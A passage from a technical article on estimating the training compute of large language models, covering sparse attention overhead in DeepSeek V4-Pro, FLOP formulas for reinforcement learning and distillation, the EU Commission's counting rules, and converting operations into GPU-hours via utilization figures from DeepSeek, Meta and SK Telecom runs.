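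V4.1-Flash has another 196 billion parameters, not included in its 552 billion, in look-up tables called Engram. These tables store lists of numbers for sequences of two to four tokens. Like an embedding table, they add almost nothing to the operation count, however large they are, but the small matrices that process the retrieved numbers do add operations.

### Sparse attention and growing sequences

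The active parameter count leaves out the operations that attention uses to compare tokens. For Llama 3.1 405B, the number of these operations depended only on the number of layers, the width and the sequence length. The same formula is wrong for V4-Pro because it overcounts some operations and undercounts others.

Its result is too low at short sequence lengths because V4-Pro's query heads have a combined size of 65,536, so each comparison takes nine times as many operations as you would estimate from the model's width. The result is far too high at long sequence lengths because V4-Pro makes many fewer comparisons than an ordinary model.

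About half its layers use compressed sparse attention. They merge the keys and values of every four tokens into one entry, and a low-compute scoring step, the indexer, selects up to 1,024 entries for each token to attend to. The rest use heavily compressed attention, which merges every 128 tokens into one entry and attends to all the entries. Both kinds of layer also attend to the 128 most recent tokens without merging them.

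In a 64K sequence, an average token attends to about 1,100 entries in each sparse layer and 400 in each heavily compressed one. Attending to one entry takes 4 × 65,536, or about 262,000, operations in the forward pass, which comes to 12 billion operations per token over the whole model. The indexer also scores every merged entry before the token, which adds 4 billion. The total of 16 billion is 16% of the 98 billion operations that the active parameters take. The backward pass roughly triples both numbers, so the percentage also holds for training.

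| Sequence length | V4-Pro's attention as a share of its weights' operations | Result of the dense formula, skipping masked positions |
|---|---|---|
| 4K | 6% | 4% |
| 16K | 19% | 15% |
| 64K | 16% | 58% |
| 1M | 110% | 940% |

These figures assume that each sequence is a single document. The share falls between 16K and 64K because DeepSeek didn't turn on entry selection until 64K, and the 16K row assumes that the sparse layers attended to all merged entries before then. At a million tokens, the indexer takes more operations than the attention it selects entries for. The savings over V3 are still large. At 64K, V3's ordinary attention takes 69% of the model's operations, according to *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core*, compared with about 14% for V4-Pro.

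#### Bounding the error

To get V4-Pro's total, an estimator would need to know how many tokens the model processed at each sequence length. DeepSeek says only that training started at 4K and moved to 16K, 64K and finally 1M. V4-Flash used dense attention for its first trillion tokens and sparse attention from the 64K stage onward. If the 64K stage began as soon as the dense stage ended, nearly all of V4-Flash's 32 trillion tokens were in sequences of 64K or longer. V4-Pro's dense stage was longer, but DeepSeek doesn't say by how much.

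If V4-Pro had trained entirely on 4K sequences, attention would add 6% to the operation count. Training entirely on million-token sequences would more than double the count, but the schedule rules that out. The schedule DeepSeek published for the later V4.1-Flash, 34 trillion tokens at 64K and then 11 trillion at 1M, offers a basis for a more realistic ceiling. If V4-Pro also trained on a quarter of its tokens at 1M and the rest at 64K, attention would add about 40%.

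Even that is probably much too high, because few documents are near a million tokens long and DeepSeek, like Meta, masks other documents in the same sequence. A short document therefore needs no more attention computation in a million-token sequence than in a short one.

Including 3.5% for multi-token prediction, V4-Pro's pretraining took between 1.0 × 10²⁵ and 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, most likely toward the lower end. The simple product of 9.7 × 10²⁴ is at most about 30% too low. That error is small enough for most purposes, but here the corrections probably move the model from just below the EU threshold to just above it.

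The same calculation for V4.1-Flash gives an attention overhead of at most 16% at 64K context and 97% at 1M. Weighting these bounds by the model's published schedule gives an overall bound of 35%, so its pretraining took between 4.3 and 5.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Developers' efficiency charts are a poor substitute for this arithmetic. DeepSeek reports that V4-Pro needs only 27% as many FLOPs per token as its predecessor V3.2 at a context of a million tokens. But it measures these in "equivalent FP8 FLOPs", which give less weight to operations on shorter number formats. In its chart for V4.1-Flash, an operation on 8-bit numbers counts as half an operation on 16-bit numbers, and one on 4-bit numbers as a quarter. An operation count for training counts each as one operation, whatever the format. The chart also shows compute per generated token rising by only a quarter between 4K and 1M tokens of context,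 partly because of an indexing shortcut that DeepSeek introduced after pretraining. Applying that growth rate to the pretraining run would make the estimate too low.

### What the total parameter count still affects

All of a model's experts take up memory, whether or not a given token uses them. For each weight, the chips hold its value, its gradient and the running averages the optimizer uses to adjust it. NVIDIA's memory figures for Llama 3.1 405B work out to about 18 bytes per parameter. At that rate, V4-Pro's 1.6 trillion parameters would need 29 terabytes, the memory of 360 80-gigabyte H100s. A dense model with 49 billion parameters, which takes about the same number of operations per token, would fit on eleven or twelve. V4-Pro probably needs somewhat less than 29 terabytes because its main optimizer, Muon, keeps one running average per weight, while the usual one, Adam, keeps two.

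Training also needs memory for activations, the intermediate results that the chips save for the backward pass. In NVIDIA's example of V3 on 256 chips, activations take up 131 of the 199.5 gigabytes that each chip would need without memory-saving techniques. Activations don't grow with the number of unused experts, so the total parameter count is only a guide to the minimum hardware needed.

When experts are spread over many chips, the chips have to exchange data. V4-Pro sends each token to six experts in each of 61 layers, using one byte for each of the token's 7,168 numbers on the way out and two on the way back. That is up to 8 megabytes per token in the forward pass alone. According to NVIDIA's engineers, this exchange can take up to 60% of the training time for a model like V3 if it isn't optimized. They also found that matrix multiplication took less than half of V3's running time,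 compared with about 70% for Llama 3.1 405B.

This delay is avoidable. DeepSeek found that communication within a V4 layer takes less time than computation, and it wrote software that does both at once. For V4-Pro, each gigabyte per second of network speed is enough for about 6 × 10¹² FLOP per second of computation. A developer with slower links or less refined software would need more GPU-hours for the same C.

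Total parameters add a few operations through the optimizer. A batch of V4-Pro's training data has up to 94.4 million tokens, enough to use nearly every expert, so the optimizer has to update all 1.6 trillion parameters after each batch. Muon needs more computation than most optimizers because it runs ten rounds of matrix multiplication for each weight matrix. For V4-Pro's experts, this takes about 2.3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per full batch, less than 1% of the 2.8 × 10¹⁹ that the active parameters require.

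## Adding the compute outside pretraining

Pretraining produces a model that can continue a text but doesn't reliably follow instructions or solve hard problems. Developers then train it further, often on text that a model has to write first. Most of this extra compute can be estimated from two numbers in the derivation of 6ND. A forward pass takes 2N FLOP per token, and a forward and backward pass together take 6N, where N is the number of active parameters.

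### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on example answers in the same way as pretraining, so it takes 6N FLOP per token. The datasets are usually small. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which describes DeepSeek's first major reasoning model, reports fine-tuning several smaller models on 800,000 examples of at most 32,768 tokens each, with two or three passes through the data. That comes to at most 79 billion tokens, about half a percent of the 14.8 trillion tokens in V3's pretraining.

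In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to a set of problems, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Writing an answer takes 2N FLOP per token. Training on it takes another 6N per token for the forward and backward passes. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026) therefore counts 8N for each token that the model both writes and trains on.

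Developers don't always train on exactly what they generate. If g is the number of tokens generated per token trained on, the formula becomes:

reinforcement learning FLOP = (2g + 6) · N · trained tokens

This is equivalent to the formula in *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026), which sums 2N for each sampled token and 6N for each token used in an update.

DeepSeek's settings for a 32-billion-parameter model give g = 1, because each round generated 8,192 answers, split them into 16 batches and used each batch once. Discarding answers raises g. DeepSeek's training method, GRPO, compares each answer's score with the average for a group of answers to the same question. If the answers in a group are all right or all wrong, their scores all equal the average and the model learns nothing from them. A developer who drops such groups has still used compute to generate them. A developer who samples R answers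 of similar length for each correct one kept uses 2RN FLOP per token kept.

Reusing answers for several updates or training on answers from another source lowers g. One method in *SFT-then-RL* combines seven of the model's own answers with one ready-made expert answer for each problem. For a model with seven billion parameters, the paper's figures imply about 15,400 generated tokens and 4,200 ready-made tokens per problem, so g is 0.79. The formula gives (2 × 0.79 + 6) × 7 × 10⁹ × 19,600 = 1.04 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per problem, which matches the paper's total.

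Some setups also run a reference model, usually an earlier copy of the model in training, on each answer to keep the new version from drifting too far from the old one. This adds 2N. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) includes it, for a total of 10N when g is 1. PPO, an older method than GRPO, also trains a value model to predict the final score from a partial answer. The value model is usually about as large as the main one, so training it adds roughly another 6N. A reward model that scores answers adds twice its own active parameter count for each token it processes. Checking a math answer or running a program's tests adds almost no FLOP, though the GPUs may have to wait for the result.

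These formulas leave out the attention term, which matters more here than in most pretraining because reasoning models write long answers.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer pretrains a model with 100 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens. It then trains the model on 1 trillion reinforcement learning tokens, generating two tokens for each one used in training. The next table converts the operations into H100-hours, assuming 35% utilization for training and 10% for generation, which uses chips less efficiently because the model produces each answer one token at a time.

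| Stage | FLOP | Utilization | H100-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on 20 trillion tokens | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 35% | 9.6 million |
| Generating 2 trillion tokens | 4 × 10²³ | 10% | 1.1 million |
| Training on 1 trillion of them | 6 × 10²³ | 35% | 0.5 million |

Reinforcement learning adds 1.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, equal to 8% of the pretraining compute, and 1.6 million GPU-hours, equal to about 17% of the pretraining GPU-hours. Generation accounts for 40% of the added FLOP but 70% of the added GPU-hours.

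The model's size cancels out of both percentages:

added FLOP ÷ pretraining FLOP = token ratio × (1 + g ÷ 3)

added time ÷ pretraining time = token ratio × (1 + g ÷ 3 × utilization ratio)

The token ratio is the number of tokens trained on in reinforcement learning divided by the number of pretraining tokens, here 1/20. The utilization ratio is training utilization divided by generation utilization, here 3.5. If the developer generated ten tokens for each one it trained on, reinforcement learning would add 22% to pretraining's operations and 63% to its time. If the developer generated two tokens for each one and generation ran at 5% utilization, the increases would be 8% and 28%.

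The difference also matters when estimating compute from GPU-hours. Applying the pretraining utilization of 35% to all 1.6 million hours would give 2.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, twice the true count.

### Distillation and synthetic data

Distillation trains a student model to imitate a teacher. The teacher can write answers for the student to learn from, or it can process the student's training text and supply a probability for every possible next token. In the second case, the teacher needs only a forward pass because its own weights don't change:

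distillation FLOP per token = 6 · N of the student + 2 · N of the teacher

If the teacher has 100 billion active parameters and the student has 10 billion, each token takes 260 billion FLOP, more than four times the compute for training the student alone. A developer can store the teacher's outputs and use them for several students, which divides the teacher's compute among the students.

In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher evaluates it:

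on-policy distillation FLOP per trained token = (2g + 6) · N of the student + 2 · N of the teacher

With models of equal size and g = 1, this comes to 10N.

Neither formula includes training the teacher, which can take far more compute than the distillation. DistilBERT, an early example from 2019, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the compute used to train the teacher, according to an article on compute policy by staff at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind.

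Generating synthetic data takes 2N FLOP per token, where N is the parameter count of the model that writes it. If that model is the same size as the one in training and the developer keeps all the output, generation adds a third to the compute for one pass through the data. If the developer keeps only a tenth, generation takes more than three times as much compute as that pass. GPT-4o wrote the synthetic data for phi-4, a weaker, 14-billion-parameter Microsoft model. Generating it took about 25% as much compute as pretraining phi-4, according to the same article, which calls phi-4 a relatively extreme case.

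Developers also use models to prepare data in ways whose compute is harder to count. Kimi K2's developers used models to build practice environments with tools, tasks and grading criteria. Others use models to filter pretraining text, which takes 2N FLOP per token, where N is the filtering model's parameter count. A filter with a billion parameters would take 2 × 10²³ FLOP to read 100 trillion tokens, or less than 2% of the pretraining compute in the worked example.

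Outsiders rarely know how much generated text a developer discarded. Epoch AI avoids this problem in its database by counting the compute for pretraining and post-training but not for synthetic data generation, so its totals can be lower than a count under the European Union's rules.

### What developers have disclosed

DeepSeek has published the GPU time for R1. It first trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, with reinforcement learning and no supervised fine-tuning. This took 512 H800s about 198 hours, or 101,000 GPU-hours. R1 took another 41,000, and creating its fine-tuning data took 5,000. The total of 147,000 would cost $294,000 at DeepSeek's assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour.

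That figure doesn't include pretraining. R1 and R1-Zero both started from V3's pretrained model. Pretraining that model took about 2.66 million GPU-hours before the extension to longer sequences, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), so the additional training for R1 took 5.5% as many GPU-hours as pretraining. V3's own post-training took only 5,000 GPU-hours, partly because V3 learned reasoning through distillation from the R1 series.

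R1's share of operations was probably smaller than its share of GPU time. Denain and Wu assume utilization of 5–20% for reinforcement learning in their main text, but 1–10% in their appendix. At 5–20% of the H800's 16-bit peak, 147,000 GPU-hours amount to between 2.6 × 10²² and 1.0 × 10²³ FLOP. V3's pretraining took 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the 6ND formula, so R1 added about 1–3% to that.

The estimate of roughly 20% that Erben and colleagues cite is therefore much too high. Epoch AI had published a similar figure before DeepSeek released the GPU-hours, assuming that R1 generated about 2 trillion tokens and used 6 × 10²³ FLOP. The chips could have performed only 5.2 × 10²³ FLOP in the reported time, even at their 16-bit peak. Using 8-bit numbers would roughly double the peak, but the run would still have needed more than 50% utilization.

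DeepSeek's training settings also suggest a lower figure. The smaller 32-billion-parameter model trained on 512 answers per step, each with at most 32,768 tokens. If R1-Zero used the same settings for 10,000 steps, it would have generated at most 170 billion tokens. Because DeepSeek used a reference model, each token takes 10N FLOP, for a total of at most 6 × 10²² FLOP, or 2% of V3's pretraining compute.

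The shares for two other reasoning models were smaller still. Nvidia used 140,000 H100-hours for reinforcement learning on Llama-Nemotron Ultra, which Epoch AI puts at less than 1% of the pretraining compute of Llama 3.1 405B, the model it came from. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning had 90 steps of reinforcement learning, with 64 problems per step and eight answers per problem. At about 10,000 tokens per answer, it generated about 460 million tokens. This took less than 10²⁰ FLOP, under 0.01% of the pretraining compute. Both models had first learned from reasoning text written by other companies' models, so we can't tell from these low shares how much compute it takes to develop such abilities from scratch.

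#### DeepSeek-V4

DeepSeek has since put much more into post-training. For V3.2, V4's predecessor, the post-training budget exceeded 10% of the pretraining cost. *DeepSeek-V4* gives no such figure, but it describes a process with many more stages than R1's. DeepSeek trained a separate specialist for each area, such as mathematics, coding and agent tasks, using fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. It also trained separate specialists for different levels of reasoning effort. The final model then learned from more than ten of these specialists through on-policy distillation.

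An estimator would have to apply the reinforcement learning formula to each specialist and then add the distillation. The distillation formula in *DeepSeek-V4* sums over all the teachers, but the final model seems to learn from only the relevant specialist on each task, and the training software sorts examples by teacher. If only one teacher evaluates each answer, distillation takes 10N per token when g is 1, compared with 28N if ten teachers did.

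As a rough guess, suppose each of ten specialists needed as many tokens as R1 and R1-Zero together. Adjusted for V4-Pro's larger active parameter count, their training would take between 3 × 10²³ and 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 3–14% of the lowest estimate of V4-Pro's pretraining compute. Longer answers and distillation would both add compute.

#### Growth since 2024

OpenAI used ten times as much compute to train its reasoning model o3 as it had used for o1, which came out four months earlier. Epoch AI infers from OpenAI's chart that the tenfold figure covers reasoning training alone. The earliest version of o1 on the chart used about a ten-thousandth of o3's compute but scored around 25% on AIME, a difficult math competition, which would be unlikely if the chart showed total compute. The article by Epoch AI and Google DeepMind staff estimates that reasoning training grew roughly tenfold every three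 to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pretraining. Epoch AI pointed out in 2025 that such growth couldn't last, because once reasoning training matched the largest training runs, perhaps within a year, it could grow only as fast as total training compute.

Published figures don't show whether that has happened. OpenAI and Anthropic released charts in November and December 2026 that track how well their models predict text after pretraining. As Kaplan notes, this measure doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning stage, so the charts don't show how large that stage was. McCandlish's ceiling for most of the 2026 Claude models doesn't separate pretraining from reinforcement learning either.

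For a 2026 frontier reasoning model whose developer hasn't disclosed the split between pretraining and post-training, a cautious range for post-training would be 10–100% of pretraining compute. The lower end comes from DeepSeek-V3.2, and the upper end assumes that reasoning training now uses as much compute as pretraining.

### Experiments, abandoned runs and reused checkpoints

The formulas above leave out the compute the developer used to work out how to train the model. For example, DeepSeek prepared for R1 by experimenting with a 30-billion-parameter model on older A100 chips, and the 147,000 GPU-hours don't include those experiments.

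The 9.6% share for OpenAI's final training runs in 2024 comes from Epoch AI, which compared press reports of OpenAI's spending with Epoch AI's own estimates for each model. According to those reports, OpenAI spent $3 billion on training compute and $1.8 billion on running models for users. The reports also included $1 billion for research compute, which was one year's portion of a cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed the cost was spread over two years, which puts actual research compute at $2 billion and total research and development at $5 billion. If it was spread over three years, the total would be $6 billion and the final runs' share would fall to 8%.

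To estimate the cost of the final runs, Epoch AI looked at models that OpenAI announced or released between the end of March 2024 and the end of March 2025. For GPT-4.5, the largest, it multiplied the number of chips by the training time and the hourly price, using ranges of 40,000–100,000 H100s, 90–165 days and $1.50–$3 per GPU-hour. The middle of those ranges gives about $390 million, out of roughly $480 million for all the final runs. For the other models, Epoch AI started from a range of FLOP. It put the reasoning training of the o-series at 1% to 30% of the base model's compute, but this uncertainty has little effect on the total because GPT-4.5 accounts for most of it.

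The reports drew on documents that OpenAI had shown investors in September 2024, so the figures for the last quarter were projections. How OpenAI separated "training" from "research" is also unknown. Final runs of released models would account for only about a sixth of the $3 billion under "training", so most of that money must have gone to other work, such as trial runs or models that OpenAI didn't release.

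The corresponding split for 2025 is not public. In an article on GPT-5, Epoch AI gave a projection of about $9 billion for OpenAI's research and development compute that year. It also argued that GPT-5's final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's. If both are right, the share of research and development compute used for final runs may have fallen further.

An abandoned run belongs to the research total, because no released model contains its results. Interruptions within a successful run are harder to classify. If a run crashes and restarts from a checkpoint (an earlier saved copy of the model), the chips process some tokens twice. An estimate from GPU-hours includes this repeated work, but 6ND does not.

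A checkpoint can also be the starting point for another model. R1 was built on V3, so its total is V3's pretraining plus the 1–3% that came afterward. Adding R1's total to V3's would count that pretraining twice. Denain and Wu count a shared base model once when they add up a company's final runs.

#### Repeating a known recipe

Someone who repeats a published recipe can avoid most experiments, abandoned runs and unreleased models. They still have to run the final pretraining and the reinforcement learning, including generating the answers they later discard. Published recipes rarely contain every setting, so some trial runs are usually necessary.

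Starting from public weights saves much more compute. Training R1 from scratch would take about 2.9 million GPU-hours at DeepSeek's efficiency, but only 147,000 starting from V3's published base model. Training a smaller model on a reasoning model's answers can take even less. DeepSeek made its distilled models this way, without using reinforcement learning on them.

If followers save on experiments, final training runs should make up a larger share of their spending. Denain and Wu found a larger share at MiniMax (22.6%) but not at Z.ai (12.3%). MiniMax's figure depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training cost they could only estimate at between $5 million and $51 million. Without the company's video models, its share falls to 12.2%.

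### What the European Commission counts

Under an annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), developers should count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities toward the threshold of 10²⁵ operations, with some exceptions.

| Use of compute | Does it count? |
|---|---|
| Pretraining and fine-tuning | Yes |
| Generating non-public training data, including discarded samples | Yes |
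| Earlier training of weights that the model starts from or merges | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training a teacher model for distillation | No |
| Training reward models and value models | No |
| Evaluations and red-teaming | No |
| Exploratory research and failed experiments with synthetic data | No |
| Recomputing activations to save memory | No |

If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, all 100 count. Answers generated during reinforcement learning are also non-public training data, so the full (2g + 6)N appears to count, however many answers the developer discards. In the worked example, this comes to 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A PPO value model would add operations that the developer could leave out of the count.

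The annex exempts the training of reward and teacher models but doesn't mention the forward passes they run while another model trains. Those passes contribute to the new model's capabilities, so they seem to count under the general rule.

A narrower definition, covering only compute that contributes directly to parameter updates, applies to models below the systemic-risk level. Developers also use it to check whether a model reaches 10²³ FLOP, the Commission's indicative threshold for a general-purpose model. A strict reading would include the 6N for training on an answer but not the 2N for generating it. Erben and colleagues had recommended counting direct contributions by default, with specific exclusions.

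The exemption for teachers can exclude a large part of a model's post-training compute from the count. DeepSeek's annotators based R1's first fine-tuning examples on R1-Zero's answers. If that makes R1-Zero a teacher, its 101,000 GPU-hours don't count, and only 46,000 of the 147,000 remain. For V4-Pro, the exemption would cover the training of all the specialists, so only the final distillation would be added to the pretraining total. If DeepSeek had instead combined the specialists by averaging their weights, all of their training would count.

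## Converting operations into GPU-hours

A run's chip time is its training compute divided by the product of each chip's peak speed and utilization. The peak speed comes from a data sheet. Utilization usually has to come from comparable runs, because few developers publish it. Both figures depend on the number format, and confusing two formats can double or halve the result.

### Peak speed and number formats

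A chip's peak FLOP/s is the number of operations it could perform each second if all its arithmetic units for a given number format worked without pause. Shorter numbers take less circuitry to multiply and less time to move, so halving their length typically doubles a chip's peak. Most recent large models trained in BF16, a 16-bit format. DeepSeek-V3 used FP8, an 8-bit format, for most of its matrix multiplications.

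The next table gives manufacturers' peaks in TFLOP/s, or 10¹² FLOP per second. "Dense" means that the chip performs every multiplication.

| Chip | 16-bit, dense | 8-bit, dense | 16-bit, "with sparsity" |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, H800 and H200 (server version) | 989 | 1,979 | 1,979 |
| H100 (PCIe card) | 756 | 1,513 | 1,513 |
| B200 and B300 | 2,250 | 4,500 | 4,500 |
| GB200 and GB300, per GPU | 2,500 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
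| Google's Ironwood TPU (2025) | 2,307 | 4,614 | none |

NVIDIA's data sheet for the H100 lists 1,979 TFLOP/s for 16-bit numbers, but according to a footnote, the speed is half that without sparsity. The higher figure applies only if two of every four weights are zero, in a pattern that lets the chip skip them. Developers don't normally pretrain large models that way, so an estimator should use the lower, dense figure. Using the sparse figure with an ordinary utilization rate halves the estimated GPU-hours. The mistake is easy to miss because 1,979 TFLOP/s is also the H100's dense peak for 8-bit numbers.

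The chip's name can also be misleading. The PCIe card in the table is an H100, but it draws half the power of the server version and has three-quarters of its peak throughput. A GB200 unit combines two GPUs with a CPU, and specifications often give the total for both GPUs or for a rack of 72.

NVIDIA made the H800 for China to comply with US export rules. According to Zhao and colleagues, it differs from the H100 in its speed on 64-bit numbers, which language models don't need, and in the links between the chips in a server, which carry 400 gigabytes per second instead of 900. Its peak speeds for training are the same. The H200 has more memory than the H100 but the same arithmetic speed.

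### Two kinds of utilization

The usual measure of utilization comes from Google's 2022 paper on its PaLM language model. As *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) restates the definition, model FLOP utilization, or MFU, compares the tokens a cluster processes per second with the number it could process at peak speed:

MFU = tokens per second × FLOP per token ÷ (number of chips × peak FLOP/s)

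The PaLM paper defines model FLOP utilization (MFU) using 6N FLOP per token plus the FLOP for attention over all positions, excluding recomputation. Hardware FLOP utilization includes recomputation, so it is a third higher than MFU if a developer repeats the whole forward pass.

*A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model from the South Korean company SK Telecom that has 33 billion active parameters and was trained on 8.2 trillion tokens. Pretraining took 512 B200s about 70 days, or 860,000 GPU-hours. The formula 6ND gives 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which works out to 524 TFLOP/s per chip, or 23% of the 16-bit peak. But SK Telecom also recomputed the activations of every layer, which the formula doesn't count. With those operations included, the chips ran at about 700 TFLOP/s, or 31% of the peak. The company recomputed activations because this freed enough memory for each chip to process four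 sequences at a time, which saved more time than the extra operations took.

An estimator who starts from 6ND needs the 23%. Using the 31% would make the GPU-hours a quarter too low.

Even figures labeled MFU can differ in what they count. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) counts six operations per active parameter and leaves out attention, which took about 2% of that model's operations. NVIDIA's benchmark instructions for Llama 3.1 405B use 2.17 × 10¹⁶ FLOP for a sequence of 8,192 tokens. This is 9% more than 6N per token, so NVIDIA evidently counts attention over all positions. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a set of tools for comparing AI clusters, calculates MFU on TPUs using only the time the chips spent on counted operations. Excluding idle time raises the percentage.

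### DeepSeek-V3

When a developer publishes GPU-hours, an outsider can solve the conversion formula for utilization:

utilization = C ÷ (GPU-hours × 3600 × peak FLOP/s)

DeepSeek-V3 has 37 billion active parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so 6ND is 3.29 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Pretraining took 2.664 million H800-hours, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*. Dividing the operations by the seconds in those hours gives 343 TFLOP/s per chip, which is 35% of the H800's 16-bit peak and 17% of its 8-bit peak.

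Both percentages are correct, but each applies only to the peak for its own number format. To estimate the hours for a similar model, an estimator could use 35% with 989 TFLOP/s or 17% with 1,979 TFLOP/s. Combining 35% with the 8-bit peak would give 1.3 million hours for V3, half the reported number.

The utilization figure must also be based on the same operation count as the compute estimate. Zhao and colleagues report that V3 trained on 272.8 billion tokens a day using 2,048 GPUs. They give two utilization figures for that speed, one that counts the masked positions in attention and one that leaves them out. Counting operations as 6ND gives a third.

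| Operations counted | FLOP per token | Share of 16-bit peak | Share of 8-bit peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active parameters only (6N) | 222 billion | 34.6% | 17.3% |
| With attention, skipping masked positions | 250 billion | 38.9% | 19.5% |
| With attention, all positions | 280 billion | 43.7% | 21.9% |

All six percentages describe chips working at the same speed. Applying the highest one to 6ND would give an estimate of 2.1 million GPU-hours, which is about a fifth too low.

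#### Why 8-bit training is less than twice as fast

Doubling the peak speed cuts training time by less than half, because only part of the work uses the shorter format. SK Telecom kept the main copies of the weights and gradients in 32 bits for its earlier model, A.X K1, and switching to 8-bit arithmetic raised speed by only 11%, according to *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026). NVIDIA measured a 22% gain for V3 on the newer GB200.

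Part of the difference probably comes from how the chips handle scaling. An 8-bit number can represent only a narrow range of values, so the software divides each matrix into small blocks and stores a scaling factor for each. On the H100 and H800, partial results must be moved out of the fast matrix units before these factors can be applied, which Zhao and colleagues describe as a substantial overhead. The B200 and GB200 can apply the factors within the matrix units.

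The simplest approach is to use the 16-bit peak for every run, including 8-bit ones, with utilization rates measured against it. The gain from 8-bit arithmetic then appears as a somewhat higher utilization rate. DeepSeek does this for V3, and CCL-Bench always uses the 16-bit peak.

#### Time missing from DeepSeek's total

DeepSeek also says that each trillion tokens took 180,000 GPU-hours. At that rate, 14.8 trillion tokens take exactly 2,664,000 GPU-hours, the reported total, and the daily speed of 272.8 billion tokens leads to the same figure. DeepSeek therefore probably calculated the total from a measured speed instead of adding up the hours it had reserved the chips.

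If so, the total leaves out time lost to hardware failures and restarts. The report says DeepSeek never had to roll the model back to an earlier state because of a problem with the training itself, but chips or network connections could still have failed. If the cluster was productive 90–95% of the time, DeepSeek would have reserved the chips for 2.8 to 3.0 million GPU-hours, and utilization over the whole run would have been 31–33%.

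### Llama 3.1 405B

Meta's figures make the effect of lost time easier to see. Its model card, reproduced in Microsoft's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B*, lists 30.84 million H100-hours for the 405-billion-parameter model. With 3.79 × 10²⁵ FLOP from 6ND, that comes to 341 TFLOP/s per chip, or about 35% of the 16-bit peak. But *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports 38–43% for the same run:

| GPUs | Sequence length | TFLOP/s per GPU | MFU |
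|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 8,192 | 430 | 43% |
| 16,384 | 8,192 | 400 | 41% |
| 16,384 | 131,072 | 380 | 38% |

Meta measured these speeds while the job was running, but the job often stopped. In one 54-day period it was interrupted 466 times. Meta had planned 47 of the interruptions, for maintenance or to change settings. The other 419 were unexpected, about one every three hours. Faulty GPUs caused 148 of those, GPU memory failures 72, software bugs 54, and network switches and cables 35.

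Each chip needs results from the others at every step, so a single failure can stop all 16,384 and force a restart from the last checkpoint. Meta automated most of the recovery, and its staff had to intervene significantly only three times. It reports that more than 90% of elapsed time was spent on useful training, a share it calls "effective training time".

The published figures account for almost all the hours. The next table assumes that training was effective exactly 90% of the time and that the 800 billion tokens of long-context training were in addition to the main 15.6 trillion.

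| Part of the run | Million H100-hours |
|---|---|
| 15.6 trillion tokens at 400 TFLOP/s | 26.3 |
| 800 billion long-context tokens at 380 TFLOP/s | 1.4 |
| Interruptions, at 10% of elapsed time | 3.1 |
| Total | 30.8 |

The close match is partly luck. The first two rows should be higher if Meta's measured speeds include attention operations, and the third should be lower if effective training time was well above 90%. The hours on the model card may also include some post-training. Still, ordinary downtime and a little uncounted training are enough to explain the gap between 35% and 41%.

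Meta's smaller models seem to have used their chips much less efficiently. The card lists 7.0 million hours for the 70-billion-parameter model and 1.46 million for the 8-billion-parameter model. If each trained on about 15 trillion tokens, utilization was 25% and 14%, respectively. Part of the drop is because attention takes a larger share of the operations in a small model. An estimator who applied the largest model's 35% utilization to the smallest model would get less than half the reported hours.

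#### How much time other runs lost

Whole-run utilization is the utilization while the job is running multiplied by the share of total time it runs productively. That share has varied widely. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024), a survey, describes a run that should have taken about 25 days at its measured MFU but lasted about 57, so about 44% of the time was productive. The run appears to be OPT-175B, which Meta trained on 992 A100s, an older Nvidia chip, with more than 40 interruptions in two weeks.

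Developers have since become much better at recovering from failures. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), a paper on network faults, reports that the Chinese company ByteDance kept effective training time at 97% over three months on 9,600 GPUs. The Beam team measured 21% utilization in steady operation and 18% after including the slow steps that follow each restart. The 18% averages only the steps the chips executed, so counting any time the job was stopped would lower it further.

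An estimator can reasonably assume that the chips in a large 2026 run are productive 85–97% of the time. This reduction applies only to utilization measured while a job was running, because rates calculated from total GPU-hours, like Llama's 35%, already include it.

### Evidence from 2026

#### A.X K1

*A.X K1 Technical Report* is unusually useful because it gives both SK Telecom's forecast and the actual outcome. The company planned to train on 1,024 H200s for 75 days and assumed, based on DeepSeek's results for V3, that each GPU would sustain 384 TFLOP/s. Together, these figures gave a budget of 2.55 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

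On the company's rented cluster, the first configuration reached only 95 TFLOP/s per GPU. Its engineers then improved the speed in three steps:

| Change | TFLOP/s per GPU | Share of 16-bit peak |
|---|---|---|
| Original configuration | 95 | 10% |
| Exchanging tokens among 8 GPUs instead of 32 | 261 | 26% |
| 8-bit arithmetic | 289 | 29% |
| Combining steps in the calculation of the prediction error | 302 | 31% |

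Almost all the improvement came from the first change. A server holds eight GPUs with fast links between them, so the experts for any token could now all sit on one server. With groups of 32, tokens had to travel between servers over the cloud provider's network, which was much slower. SK Telecom used the same software for this exchange as DeepSeek, but the software works best with direct access to the network hardware, which rented clusters don't always provide.

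The best speed was still a fifth below the forecast, so after several days the company enlarged the cluster to 1,536 GPUs. Pretraining took about 73 days and used 2.6 to 2.7 million GPU-hours, over 40% more than planned.

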